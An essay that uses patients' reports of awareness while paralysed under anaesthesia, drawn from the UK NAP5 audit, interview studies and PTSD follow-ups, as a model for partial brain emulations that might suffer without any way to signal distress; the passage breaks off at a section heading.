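# Awareness under anaesthesia with paralysis as a model for brain emulations that cannot signal distress

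## Anaesthesia, paralysis and brain emulations: what is being compared

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a patient can undergo surgery without experiencing it. Occasionally it fails and the patient becomes conscious during the operation, which anaesthetists call accidental awareness. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (Odor, 2026) defines it as an unintended return of consciousness between the planned start of anaesthesia and the planned waking. Estimates of its frequency range from about 1 in 19,600 anaesthetics to 1 or 2 in 1,000, depending on how investigators look for it. If the patient has also been given a drug that paralyses the muscles, they may hear the surgeon and feel the incision while lying still.

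Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a particular brain into software. Nobody has done this for a human brain, and researchers may have to build an emulation piece by piece. A half-finished emulation might contain circuits for sensation and emotion but no working way to move, speak or send a message. If such a system can suffer, its position might resemble that of the paralysed patient.

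### Anaesthesia as several drugs at once

Anaesthetists commonly divide general anaesthesia into hypnosis (unconsciousness and amnesia), analgesia (pain relief) and muscle relaxation. No single drug does all three well. According to the review *Pharmacokinetic-pharmacodynamic relationship of anesthetic drugs*, opioids such as fentanyl mainly relieve pain and are only weakly sedative, even at very high concentrations. Propofol, thiopentone, etomidate and midazolam are mainly hypnotics and have almost no effect on pain when given alone. Combining an opioid with a hypnotic reduces the response to painful stimuli by much more than the sum of their separate effects. To relax muscles, anaesthetists use neuromuscular blocking drugs, which stop nerve signals from contracting skeletal muscle.

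These drugs relax the jaw and vocal cords, so that a breathing tube can go into the windpipe, and the muscles of the trunk, which makes artificial ventilation and some surgery easier. Anaesthetists in the United Kingdom use them in 46% of general anaesthetics, according to *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo's 2014 chapter of the national audit of accidental awareness. The drugs also let the anaesthetist give less anaesthetic, which improves safety and speeds recovery. However, a lightly anaesthetised patient is more likely to wake, according to the meta-analysis *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*.

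Because the drugs are separate, the hypnotic can fail while the patient remains paralysed. Cook and Pandit, in the *Introduction* to the same audit, give two basic ways this can happen. Too little anaesthetic may reach the body, for instance because the supply lapses while staff move the patient into the operating theatre, or because someone picks up the wrong syringe and gives the paralysing drug first. Or the patient may be resistant to a dose that is enough for most people. Awake paralysis, meaning consciousness during neuromuscular block, can therefore occur in patients with no anaesthetic in the blood, in those with nearly enough, and anywhere in between.

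The patient's state in between is hard to describe, because anaesthesia probably does not work like a switch. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that propofol and the inhaled anaesthetics mostly disrupt communication between brain regions, while local firing and some sensory responses continue. Odor instead compares anaesthesia to a panel of dimmer switches, each acting on a different component of experience.

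### From a motor command to a muscle

A decision to raise a hand starts as activity in the motor areas of the brain. Signals pass down the spinal cord to motor neurons, whose long fibres end just short of the muscle. Snake venoms can cause paralysis at this gap, so *Neurotoxicity in Snakebite*, a review, describes how signals normally cross it. An electrical impulse reaches the end of the nerve fibre and opens calcium channels in its membrane. Calcium flows in and sets off a chain of protein interactions, which fuse small packets of a chemical messenger, acetylcholine, with the membrane. The packets release the acetylcholine, which diffuses across the gap.

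Acetylcholine binds to nicotinic acetylcholine receptors on the muscle fibre. Each receptor is a ring of five protein subunits around a central pore. Binding opens the pore, charged particles flow through, and the resulting electrical change makes the fibre contract. The enzyme acetylcholinesterase then breaks down the acetylcholine, which ends the signal.

Rocuronium and suxamethonium (succinylcholine in American usage) both occupy acetylcholine's binding site on the muscle receptor, but they disable the receptor differently. Goswami, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Structural interplay of anesthetics and paralytics on muscle nicotinic receptors*, used an electron microscope to image the drugs bound to frozen receptors from the electric organ of a ray, which have long been used as a model of the human muscle receptor. Suxamethonium is two acetylcholine molecules joined end to end. Like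 acetylcholine, it first opens the pore, and the muscles twitch; in young, muscular patients the twitching can be dramatic, according to *Neuromuscular Weakness and Paralysis Produced by Snakebite Envenoming*. But because suxamethonium resists acetylcholinesterase, it stays longer, and the receptor enters a desensitised state in which the pore no longer conducts even with the drug bound. Rocuronium does not open the pore. It holds open a flap of protein beside the binding site and keeps the receptor in its closed, resting form. With either drug, the nerve continues to release acetylcholine but the muscle does not respond.

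The effects of hypnotics and paralysing drugs overlap slightly. Goswami and colleagues found that etomidate, a hypnotic, also binds to the muscle receptor and favours the desensitised state, so it adds a little to the paralysis. The paralysing drug rocuronium has no matching effect on the brain. It can attach to some receptors of the kind that neurons carry, but its molecule is permanently charged and very little of it crosses from the blood into the brain. Odor writes that neuromuscular blocking drugs do not affect consciousness but prevent others from observing it.

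### What the block removes and what it leaves

Full block removes everything that depends on skeletal muscle: limb movement, facial expression, speech, control of gaze, and breathing. The patient will die within minutes unless someone ventilates the lungs. The anaesthetist also loses the most obvious warning that the anaesthetic is failing, which is movement by the patient.

A paralysed patient given too little hypnotic can still hear, feel touch and pain, think, be frightened and try to move. Motor commands still form and travel down the nerves as far as the nerve-muscle junction. The heart and glands do not rely on the muscle receptor, so they still respond, and a frightened patient may have a racing pulse, raised blood pressure or tears. Pandit and colleagues regard these signs as unreliable. Surgery and other drugs can produce them in unconscious patients, and some patients have been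 awake without showing them.

Paralysis and pain are also separable. Surgeons perform many operations on fully conscious patients with only part of the body numbed, but few people can tolerate being awake and totally paralysed for even a short time. Pandit and colleagues therefore conclude that the main purpose of general anaesthesia is to make paralysis bearable, and that pain is secondary. They would rename most of the problem "unintended awareness during neuromuscular blockade". Their claim about the purpose of anaesthesia is a strong one, and one can adopt the more exact name without accepting it.

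### Being conscious and remembering it

*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* defines consciousness as any subjective experience, connectedness as experience of the outside environment, and responsiveness as visible behaviour. A dreamer is conscious but disconnected. People anaesthetised with ketamine may lie unresponsive and afterwards describe vivid experiences unrelated to the room. A patient who is awake but paralysed is conscious and usually connected, but unresponsive. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* uses this case to show how far behaviour can diverge from experience.

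Memory adds a further complication. Explicit recall is a memory of the episode that the patient can later report. Implicit memory is subtler: something that happened during the operation affects later behaviour without the patient remembering it, as when a word from a recording comes to mind more readily the next day. Such an effect shows that the brain registered the word. It does not show that the patient consciously heard it, as Kordas stresses. (Odor uses "implicit recall" more loosely, for awareness that leaves no clear memory but may surface as depression or changed behaviour.)

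A patient can also be conscious and remember nothing. Most anaesthetic drugs impair memory at doses too low to cause unconsciousness, and Kordas describes experiments in mice that separate the two effects. Mice bred without one component of a receptor in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, kept their memory under etomidate, although the drug sedated them as much as it did ordinary mice. So a patient could be awake and distressed during an operation and have nothing to report afterwards. *General Anesthesia*, a review of anaesthesia as a tool for studying consciousness, also notes that questioning patients after they recover misses any experience that left no explicit memory. Most studies of accidental awareness nevertheless count only the episodes that patients remember.

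### Emulating a brain, whole or in part

The standard account of whole brain emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. The idea is to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They separate this from mere simulation with a little notation. Take a system whose state *x* changes from one moment to the next by some rule *f*, given an input *I*, and whose output *O* depends on its state through another rule, *g*:

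*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A simulation produces the same output as the original for the same input, within some tolerance, by any means. An emulation must do so using the same function *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one because it never captured the processes that produced the text. For an emulation to count as "whole", they require the model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the original brain.

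Sandberg and Bostrom use "partial brain emulation" for an emulation of a subsystem or a small volume of brain. The comparison with anaesthesia needs a slightly broader definition that includes an emulation of most of a brain in which some systems do not work. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a team could get *f* right for a large part of a brain and leave *g* unwritten. The result would fail the strict definition, which also requires matching output, but its internal activity could still be much like the original's. The activity would not be identical, because much of an animal's sensory input at any moment results from what the animal has just done, and an emulation that does nothing would receive the wrong *I*.

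These definitions leave open whether an emulation would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "mind emulation" only for an emulation that has the subjective states of a mind, and they deliberately do not examine that criterion.

### Why output might come last

Part of the reason is the likely order of research. Sandberg and Bostrom call the retina a promising early target because it is accessible, well studied and not too complex. They suggest moving from there to the brain's visual relay station and then the visual cortex, each of which has fairly well-defined inputs from the stage before. A programme that followed this route would emulate seeing well before moving, but it would not reach fear. A visual cortex on its own is unlikely to feel terror. Mood also depends on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how neurons respond, and Zanichelli and colleagues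 report that current models still largely omit them.

The more worrying cases come later, when an emulation includes most of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a scan that includes the brain but leaves out the spinal cord. The cord's circuits learn, and they hold some of a person's acquired control over their body. If engineers attached a generic cord instead, the emulation might need what would feel to it like months of rehabilitation, with its simulated body "essentially paralysed" in the meantime. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this mainly as a limit on the emulation's usefulness. Scanning the cord as well would seem to add little work, since the human cord has roughly one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, but engineers would first have to recognise the need to do it.

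Zanichelli and colleagues describe embodiment as a separate step, in which engineers encode light, sound and hormones as inputs to the model and decode its activity into movement or language. They add that consistently integrating models with interactive environments is not yet standard practice. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation could run for a short time without a body or any communication with the outside world, but they expect it to need both to function long term. On their scale of success, a "functional brain emulation" need only show the basic activity of a brain, such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep, and appropriate behaviour is not required until the next level. A team might reasonably connect the inputs and run the emulation to see whether its activity looked right, leaving the outputs for later.

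Whether an emulation project passes through a silent intermediate stage depends on the choices engineers make. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect body simulation to be a major bottleneck, and a project that begins with a whole small animal, as simulations of worms already do, would develop sensing and movement together.

### The comparison and its questions

In awake paralysis, a drug blocks transmission from the nerves to the muscles while sensation, thought and emotion continue. The people in the room may mistake the patient's stillness for unconsciousness. In the emulation case, software reproduces sensory and emotional processing but has no output channel, so its activity cannot produce behaviour or messages that others can observe. The people running it would see no sign of distress, whether or not there was any. The proposed lesson is that the absence of visible distress should count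 for as little in an emulation as it does in a paralysed patient.

Anders Sandberg has raised the general worry himself, telling Gizmodo that emulations might hold rights and yet lead existences not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, also proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals. Applying the anaesthetic analogy raises questions that are easy to run together:

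- Is there any experience in the emulation? With patients this is seldom in doubt, because they recover and can describe what happened. An emulation that has never had an output channel offers no such testimony.
- If there is experience, is it bad? Paralysis might be distressing in itself, or only because of pain, surprise or the belief that one is dying, and an emulation might lack some of these.
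- Could anyone tell? An emulation's operators might have a readout, a direct record of its internal states far more complete than anything an anaesthetist has. They would still need to know which patterns in it meant distress.

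## What paralysed patients report: the UK national audit and interview studies

Most of the evidence on awake paralysis during surgery comes from patients who remembered it afterwards. Some researchers wait for patients to come forward, while others question everyone who has had an anaesthetic and usually find about thirty times as many cases. In studies that question everyone, the paralysing drug also appears to be a much less important cause of awareness, which suggests that paralysis mainly affects how bad the episode is.

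### How the audit gathered its cases

The largest collection of patient reports comes from the UK's Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), published in 2014. It covered every public hospital in the UK and Ireland from June 2012 to May 2013. Volunteer anaesthetists, each co-ordinating one or more hospitals, asked colleagues in surgery, nursing, psychiatry and other departments to pass on any new complaint from a patient who had been aware when they expected to be unconscious. The co-ordinators filed a return every month, even if they had heard of no cases. All 269 in the UK did so for the whole year, and 108 of them never had a case.

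The audit counted a report only if it was the patient's first to the health service. The operation could have taken place at any time, and the longest delay between operation and report was 62 years, according to Cook and Pandit in *NAP5 Executive Summary and Recommendations*. Patients made 95% of the reports without prompting.

A panel then met monthly to judge the cases. At least four members read and classified each report, and a larger group of 12 to 16 reviewed their decision. The organisers repeatedly warned the panel about hindsight bias and about agreeing for the sake of agreement. The panel never met the patients or saw the original notes, only the co-ordinator's summary, so it probably missed some detail about what the patients felt.

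The panel reviewed 300 reports in full. It judged 110 to be certain or probable cases of accidental awareness and 31 to be possible cases, in which the story fitted but lacked detail or corroboration. Most of the audit's analysis concerns these 141. The rest included 32 patients who had received only sedation, 70 whose notes were unavailable, 31 whose accounts were too lacking in detail or too unlikely, and a small group, described below, most of whom staff had paralysed by mistake.

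### Two ways of counting

To calculate rates from the reports, the organisers separately surveyed anaesthetic activity and estimated that about 2.8 million general anaesthetics were given in the UK each year. There was one report for every 19,600 anaesthetics. The rate was about 1 in 8,200 when the patient had received a neuromuscular blocking drug and about 1 in 135,900 when they had not. The audit's journal summary, *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014), gives 95% confidence intervals of 1 in 7,030 to 9,700 with the drug and 1 in 78,600 to 299,000 without it.

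Most studies that question every patient use a short script called the Brice interview. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, anything in between, any dreams, and the worst thing about the operation. For *Awareness during anaesthesia* (2000), Sandin, Enlund and colleagues interviewed 11,785 Swedish patients three times. They found 18 who had been aware, of whom only six mentioned it in the recovery unit, seven more one to three days after surgery, and the last five after one to two weeks.

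Sebel, Bowdle and colleagues (2004), in *The Incidence of Awareness During Anesthesia*, used the same approach at seven American hospitals, with funding from a company that sells awareness monitors. They found 25 cases in 19,575 patients (0.13%), 14 of which were identified only at the second interview. Most studies of this kind find 1 or 2 cases per 1,000 patients, but one hospital quality programme that stopped asking after 48 hours found about 1 in 14,500.

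The Swedish study also compared patients with and without a paralysing drug:

| | With paralysing drug | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP5 (patients come forward) | 155 in 1,272,700 (1 in 8,200) | 11 in 1,494,000 (1 in 135,900) | about 17 |
| Sandin and colleagues (everyone questioned) | 14 in 7,753 (0.18%) | 4 in 4,032 (0.10%) | 1.8 |

The Swedish ratio is based on only four unparalysed patients. Its 95% interval, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about 0.6 to 5.5, so the study does not establish that paralysed patients are aware more often. The interval for the audit's ratio runs from about 9 to 30, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between the two ratios. Drug errors do not explain the gap either. The audit's figures include patients whom staff accidentally paralysed before giving any anaesthetic, and almost all of these patients fall in the first column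 by definition. But the ratio is still about 15 when they and the intensive-care cases are excluded.

A better explanation is that paralysed patients are much more likely to complain. If the Swedish rates held in the UK, about 2,300 paralysed patients and 1,500 unparalysed ones would remember being awake each year. The audit received 155 reports from paralysed patients and 11 from unparalysed ones, or roughly one in 15 against one in 135. On these assumptions, aware patients were about nine times as likely to report it if they had been paralysed.

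Cook and Pandit suggest that patients may stay silent because the episode was too trivial to mention or because it was too traumatic to talk about. There are examples of both. One patient in a published case answered yes in a Brice interview but thought the experience too trivial to discuss further, while some of the audit's patients had avoided medical care for decades. Paralysed patients make up 93% of the audit, but they ought to be scarce in it if trauma were the main reason for silence. Triviality also fits the rates of distress. About a third of aware patients in two large interview studies described pain or distress, compared with about half of those who came forward to the audit.

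Other factors probably widen the gap. One may be that interviews count patients who were never aware. In the audit's chapter on patients' experiences, Pandit, Wang and Andrade cite a study in which patients who had not had a general anaesthetic reported awareness as often as those who had. Such errors should be about equally common with and without a paralysing drug, so including them would pull the Swedish ratio down towards 1.

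The audit's ratio may err in the other direction. Accounts from unparalysed patients tended to be vague, and a panel looking for detail may have rejected more of them. The audit also divided complaints about operations from any year by the number of anaesthetics given in 2013, and a quarter of the 141 cases were at least a year old. Sandin notes in *Awareness 1960* that by 2001 the laryngeal mask, which keeps the airway open without a tube in the windpipe, had made paralysis unnecessary in many operations. Some of the older complaints therefore date from a time when anaesthetists paralysed more of their patients.

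Paralysis could still cause some extra awareness by preventing movements that would warn the anaesthetist. One young patient in the audit, who had not received a paralysing drug, sat up on the operating table and tried to grab the surgeon. The anaesthetist quickly gave more anaesthetic, and the patient later described the episode as a dream. A paralysed patient in the same state would have stayed awake for longer. However, unparalysed patients do not always move when they are awake. Two of Sandin's four unparalysed patients had realised during surgery that they were awake, and both said that they had not tried to move.

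I take the Swedish figure, though imprecise, as a closer estimate of the drug's effect on consciousness than the audit's figure of 17. Most of the difference between the two probably reflects what paralysed patients went through.

### What patients felt

The most common complaints among the 141 were being unable to move (42%) and unable to communicate (41%), followed by hearing noise or voices (37%). About a fifth felt touch without pain, and about a fifth felt the breathing tube going in. Eighteen percent felt pain, and 11% felt that they were suffocating or could not breathe. Patients typically reported two of these experiences. The vast majority of episodes lasted under five minutes.

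Patients can be paralysed without feeling paralysed. More than nine in ten of these patients had received a paralysing drug, but fewer than half described being unable to move. Some were aware only briefly, such as for a few seconds of conversation, and may never have tried to move.

Patients in the interview studies reported a similar mixture of experiences. Of Sebel's 25 patients, 12 heard something, 12 could not move or breathe, nine felt anxiety or stress and seven felt pain. One woman, who overheard the surgical team discussing her tattoos, said it was dark and "like being in a box". Another patient tried to move a hand to show that no air was coming through the mask, decided this was death, and gave up. A 21-year-old heard a voice saying "careful, careful" during an eye operation and was not bothered.

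Samuelsson and colleagues (2007), whose study Pandit and colleagues summarise, asked patients about to have an anaesthetic whether they had ever been aware during an earlier one, and accepted 46 of the accounts. These patients reported helplessness (57%), fear (54%) and panic (43%), and two-thirds had tried to communicate. Eighty per cent felt that they had understood what was happening and 65% had an acute emotional reaction, so at least 45% had such a reaction despite feeling that they understood.

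To compare episodes, the audit used the Michigan Awareness Classification Instrument, which sorts them by content:

- Class 0: no awareness
- Class 1: isolated sounds
- Class 2: touch, including the feel of the breathing tube
- Class 3: pain
- Class 4: paralysis, meaning a feeling of being unable to move, speak or breathe
- Class 5: paralysis and pain together

The letter D after the number means the patient was distressed at the time. A patient who heard voices and was frightened by them is classed as 1D. The numbers are based on what the patient felt, not on which drugs they had received.

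In their chapter on paralysing drugs, Pandit and colleagues report distress in 51% of all cases where the patient had received such a drug. The figure rose to 61% among patients who felt paralysed and to 77% (17 of 22) among those who felt both paralysis and pain. The panel found that paralysis was the main cause of distress for 67% of the distressed patients. Difficulty in breathing troubled 15%, and 11% complained of pain without paralysis. Four patients mentioned a fear of dying, and two believed they were dead.

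This gradient does not prove that paralysis caused the harm. A patient who notices that they cannot move and also feels the cutting is probably more awake than one who catches a few words, and so more able to be frightened. Episodes at the end of surgery help a little to isolate the effect of paralysis, because the cutting is over. According to Palmer, O'Sullivan and Radcliffe, almost a fifth of the audit's reports came from this stage, usually because the paralysing drug had outlasted the anaesthetic, and 85% of these patients were distressed at being awake and paralysed. One of them could hardly see the staff moving and talking nearby and feared that the paralysis was permanent.

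The length of an episode seemed to matter less. Distressed patients estimated a median of 180 seconds and the others 60, but the estimates varied so widely that the audit found no clear association between length and distress.

### Three patients

One patient reported no pain and, even when asked directly, denied having felt paralysed, but was severely distressed at "being alive only in the head". The patient felt as if only their brain and ears still worked, and compared it to being in a crypt. They heard everything people said and felt someone lift their leg and draw something like a pencil along it, which had really happened. They then felt the incision without pain. The patient later had a psychotic episode and developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

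This case is a 2D (touch with distress) on the Michigan definitions, below the classes for pain and paralysis. The scale has no class for the feeling of having lost one's body. This account is the closest in the audit to the imagined emulation that has sensation but no means of acting, and it suggests that a person can find such a state terrible without noticing any failed attempt to move. But it is a single case, and the patient's later psychosis makes it harder to know how much of the account describes the operation itself.

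A second patient felt paralysis and pain during urgent abdominal surgery, and saw bright lights through closed eyelids. The patient wanted to ask for painkillers but could not. The pain was unpleasant, but the paralysis did not worry the patient much, because the patient knew that "you were supposed to be paralysed during the operation". The patient reported the episode a year later and did not mind the idea of another anaesthetic.

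The third was an elderly patient having an orthopaedic operation. Staff failed to restart the anaesthetic gas after moving the patient into the theatre, and noticed only when the patient's blood pressure rose at the first cut. By then the patient had felt the knee open "like a flower" and flesh pulled apart, and had tried to shout and move. The patient was terrified and later had flashbacks.

### How typical the distress is

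The panel judged that 65 of 138 patients (47%) had not been distressed, though some of them had felt pain and paralysis. A few accounts were positive. One patient, who overheard the surgeons discussing where to cut and later quoted them exactly, had been interested rather than concerned. Another thanked the anaesthetists for their efforts with a difficult breathing tube.

The proportion of patients who report mental distress depends heavily on how researchers find them. Sandin compares five studies. Mental distress affected 92% of 26 patients referred by colleagues and 78% of 27 who answered advertisements. The figure was 49% in a study that used both methods and 47% in a study by his own group, which questioned every patient. A review of insurers' files on malpractice claims found only 11%, perhaps because these files aren't written to record feelings. Reports of pain varied much less, from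 21% to 41%. The early picture of awareness as almost always terrifying came largely from people who had a reason to volunteer. Among patients who remember an episode, between a third and a half seems a fair estimate of the proportion who were distressed.

Neither method catches the episodes that patients forgot. False memories are probably uncommon among spontaneous reports. Pandit, Wang and Andrade argue that most patients do not know enough about what happens in an operating theatre to invent a convincing account. Delay makes the details less certain, especially for unparalysed patients. About half of the 11 reports from these patients came more than three years after the operation, and one came almost 40 years after.

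Those 11 are also the audit's only comparison group. The panel classed just three of them as certain or probable. Neither these three nor the one unparalysed patient in the drug-error category reported pain or paralysis. In the Swedish study, none of the four unparalysed patients was anxious while awake or had later symptoms, whereas 11 of the 14 paralysed patients had pain, anxiety or later symptoms.

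In both sets of cases, awareness was usually milder without paralysis, but there are too few cases to show that this is always true. Five of Sebel's 25 patients have no paralysing drug listed, and one of them described sharp, intense pain and the feeling of bone being cut away from the neck.

### Paralysed with no anaesthetic: the 17 drug errors

Most patients in the audit had some anaesthetic in the blood, which could have dulled their fear as well as their memory. For a small group this was not so. Cook, O’Connor and Mackay describe 17 patients who were awake because staff had given the wrong drug, usually after confusing two syringes of the same size or filling one from the wrong ampoule. In the commonest kind of error, an anaesthetist reached for a sedative, a painkiller or a harmless flush of salt water and injected a paralysing drug. In three cases the paralysing drug was intended,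 but the hypnotic that should have come first was missing. Grouping the chapter's case list by type of error gives these figures:

| Error | Patients | Felt paralysed | Distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysing drug in place of the sedative midazolam | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Paralysing drug in place of the painkiller fentanyl | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Paralysing drug in place of an anti-sickness drug or a saline flush | 4 | 4 | 4 |
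| Antibiotic or water in place of the hypnotic thiopentone | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Local anaesthetic in place of an antibiotic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 14 | 11 |

The chapter's text gives 15 as the number of patients who felt paralysed. It also mentions one patient with both pain and paralysis who does not appear in the case list. The last patient in the table remembered parts of being resuscitated after the local anaesthetic made their heart and breathing fail, so this was not a case of awake paralysis.

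Nearly all the errors happened before surgery began, when there was no incision to feel. By the patients' own estimates, the median episode lasted 60 seconds and the shortest lasted five. Yet 11 of the 17 patients (65%) were distressed, compared with 54% of the certain or probable cases in the main group. With so few patients, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Of the 14 patients in this group who had felt paralysed, 11 (79%) were distressed, about the same rate as among patients in the main group who felt paralysis and pain together. None of the three who had not felt paralysed was distressed. Severe pain is clearly not necessary for distress.

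A middle-aged patient who was due to have an abscess drained was given the paralysing drug suxamethonium instead of an anti-sickness drug. The anaesthetist noticed at once, and the patient was aware for only 30 seconds. In the recovery room the patient was extremely distressed and described being paralysed, unable to breathe and sure of dying. Other patients reacted calmly to being awake and paralysed. In one emergency operation the team injected an antibiotic instead of the anaesthetic thiopentone, then paralysed the patient as planned. The experience lasted up to two minutes, and the patient remembered being unable to breathe, the pressure on the neck and the tube going into the throat, but was not overly concerned.

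The longest episode lasted 15 minutes. The anaesthetist had meant to give an anxious young patient a small dose of midazolam before an orthopaedic operation. The patient stopped responding, so the anaesthetist began ventilating by hand through a mask and told the patient to breathe deeply and open their eyes. The patient heard these instructions, could not obey them and feared death. Two senior colleagues came to help. Eventually someone noticed that the patient was behaving like someone whose paralysing drug had not fully worn off, and the team gave a drug to reverse the paralysis. As far as the audit could tell, the patient never received an anaesthetic.

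During those 15 minutes, several trained people were watching the patient closely for a response. They took the lack of response for a problem with the patient's level of consciousness because they did not know the patient was paralysed.

These cases involved no surgical pain and little anaesthetic, but the paralysis was still a shock. Most of the 14 patients who felt paralysed had been about to have a general anaesthetic, and they lost the ability to move without warning. Some quickly learned why. Pandit and colleagues describe a patient who received suxamethonium by mistake and feared a fatal stroke, but was very reassured when the anaesthetist immediately said, "I know what's happening and I can fix it".

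## Later trauma: follow-up studies of patients who were aware

The patient whose anaesthetist said "I can fix it" had flashbacks for two or three days and little trouble after that. Another patient described by Pandit and colleagues also received the paralysing drug before the anaesthetic and heard the anaesthetist say "oh dear that was muscle relaxant". This patient feared death at the time, and afterwards slept badly, dreaded future anaesthetics and worried every day about dying.

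In follow-up studies, patients who were aware under anaesthesia had more lasting symptoms than similar patients who stayed unconscious. The proportion who develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is much less certain, with published rates ranging from 0 to about 70%.

### The symptoms

PTSD can develop after a person has felt that their life was in danger. Pandit, Wang and Andrade divide the symptoms into three groups in *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*. Hyperarousal is persistent anxiety, with a racing heart, sweating and constant watchfulness. Re-experiencing includes flashbacks, in which the sights, sounds and smells of the operating theatre return so strongly that the person may have to stop driving or working. Avoidance is staying away from anything that might set off a flashback, which for patients who were aware can include hospitals, doctors and even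 medical scenes on television.

One patient in the audit remembered something plugging the mouth, a feeling of suffocation and the start of surgery. The patient tried to cry so that the staff would notice, and did not expect to survive. Afterwards the patient had flashbacks and panic attacks, feared the dark, saw the anaesthetist's face when asleep and could not lie flat.

Memories usually lose much of their sensory detail as the brain stores them. Extreme fear can disrupt this process, and recalling the event then feels like reliving it.

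Many patients have only some of these symptoms. Some may avoid medical care for years without meeting the criteria for PTSD, and others may develop depression or a phobia with no obvious connection to the operation. Symptoms may last a few weeks or a lifetime, and sometimes appear only when the person needs another anaesthetic. Effective treatments include forms of cognitive behavioural therapy in which the patient gradually confronts the memory.

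### Distress at the time and harm afterwards

The NAP5 panel graded each patient's later psychological harm. "Moderate" meant moderate anxiety about future anaesthetics or related care, perhaps with some effect on daily life. "Severe" meant striking or long-term effects, such as recurrent nightmares or severe anxiety about health care. Of the 138 patients whom the panel could assess, 57 (41%) had moderate or severe harm, and nearly all of them had been distressed during the episode:

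| | Moderate or severe harm | No harm or low harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed at the time | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Not distressed | 2 | 66 | 68 |

Pandit, Wang and Andrade summarise the link as an odds ratio of 121. The odds of harm are the number of patients harmed divided by the number not harmed, so the ratio is

(55 ÷ 15) ÷ (2 ÷ 66) = 121

Distressed patients were about 27 times as likely to suffer harm (79% against 3%), not 121 times. The odds ratio also depends heavily on the two harmed patients in the bottom row. If there had been eight, the ratio would have been about 28. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the table runs from roughly 27 to 550.

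The panel may have further inflated the link between distress and later harm, because its members judged both from the same written summary. A patient who has nightmares about an operation is likely to describe it as terrifying, and a reader who learns of the nightmares may assume terror even if the summary does not mention it. The panel was also often predicting later harm, because about half of the patients reported their experience within a week of surgery. Some early symptoms will have faded, and other patients will have become ill after the audit had recorded no harm.

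The link is probably real, though. In the study that drew its 46 cases from people awaiting surgery, those who had a strong emotional reaction at the time were also more likely to have later symptoms. They too described both the reaction and the symptoms in a single interview, so their accounts are better evidence that the link exists than of how strong it is.

Moderate or severe harm was also more common among patients who had felt pain or paralysis (51%) than among those who had only heard sounds or felt touch (25%). The length of the episode did not clearly predict distress or later harm, and even a few seconds of paralysis sometimes had lasting effects. The patients whom staff paralysed by mistake, most of them with no anaesthetic, did worst as a group. Their median grade of harm was moderate, compared with low for the certain or probable cases of accidental awareness.

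Patients who had believed they were dead, dying or permanently paralysed were especially likely to have serious later symptoms. What people told them afterwards may also have mattered. One patient who had been terrified of dying was reassured to learn at home that the whole family apparently woke up during operations. Another was upset when nurses dismissed the experience as a bad dream. The audit found no statistical relationship between the quality of care and later harm, but few patients received poor care, and staff may have made more effort with those who were obviously suffering.

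### Comparisons with patients who stayed unconscious

Serious illness and surgery can be traumatic even when the anaesthetic works, so some of the harm in the audit may have had other causes. To separate these from the effects of awareness, Leslie, Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-aware trial*, followed up patients from a trial of a brain monitor meant to prevent awareness, in which there were 13 confirmed cases. The researchers aimed to compare each surviving aware patient with four others of the same sex and similar age who had had the same type of surgery at the same hospital at about the same time, and they interviewed the patients face to face.

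Five of the seven aware patients in the comparison had developed PTSD (71%), compared with three of the 25 controls (12%). A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. But the 71% rate is imprecise because it is based on only seven people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%. The patients were also a high-risk surgical group.

A larger study drew on three later prevention trials in the United States and Canada. Whitlock, Avidan and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological Sequelae of Surgery in a Prospective Cohort of Patients*, matched 68 patients with definite or possible awareness to 418 who denied any. A median of two years after surgery, 219 of these patients completed a PTSD checklist:

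| | Aware | Not aware |
|---|---|---|
| Above the screening cutoff for PTSD symptoms | 15 of 35 (43%) | 29 of 184 (16%) |
| Also had the range of symptoms needed for a diagnosis | 5 of 35 (14%) | 14 of 184 (7.6%) |

The difference in the first row is too large to put down to chance, but the one in the second could easily be chance. Awareness was still associated with PTSD symptoms after the researchers allowed for other risk factors, such as poor social support, earlier psychiatric problems and the belief during surgery that one's life was in danger. Another was dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or from what is happening, which the researchers thought might be part of how surgery leads to PTSD symptoms.

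About one in six controls had symptoms above the cutoff without having been aware. Compared with the controls, 27 more in every 100 aware patients had symptoms above the cutoff, and about seven more in every 100 had probable PTSD. Only about half of the aware patients completed the checklist, and those who did not might have been more or less troubled than those who did.

In a third comparison, *Long-Term Psychosocial Outcomes after Intraoperative Awareness with Recall* (2014), Laukkala, Ranta and colleagues gave psychiatric interviews to nine patients a median of 17 years after a documented episode, and to nine matched controls. They found no difference between the groups in psychiatric illness, psychosocial wellbeing or quality of life. With nine people in each group, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect.

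### Why the rates run from 0 to about 70%

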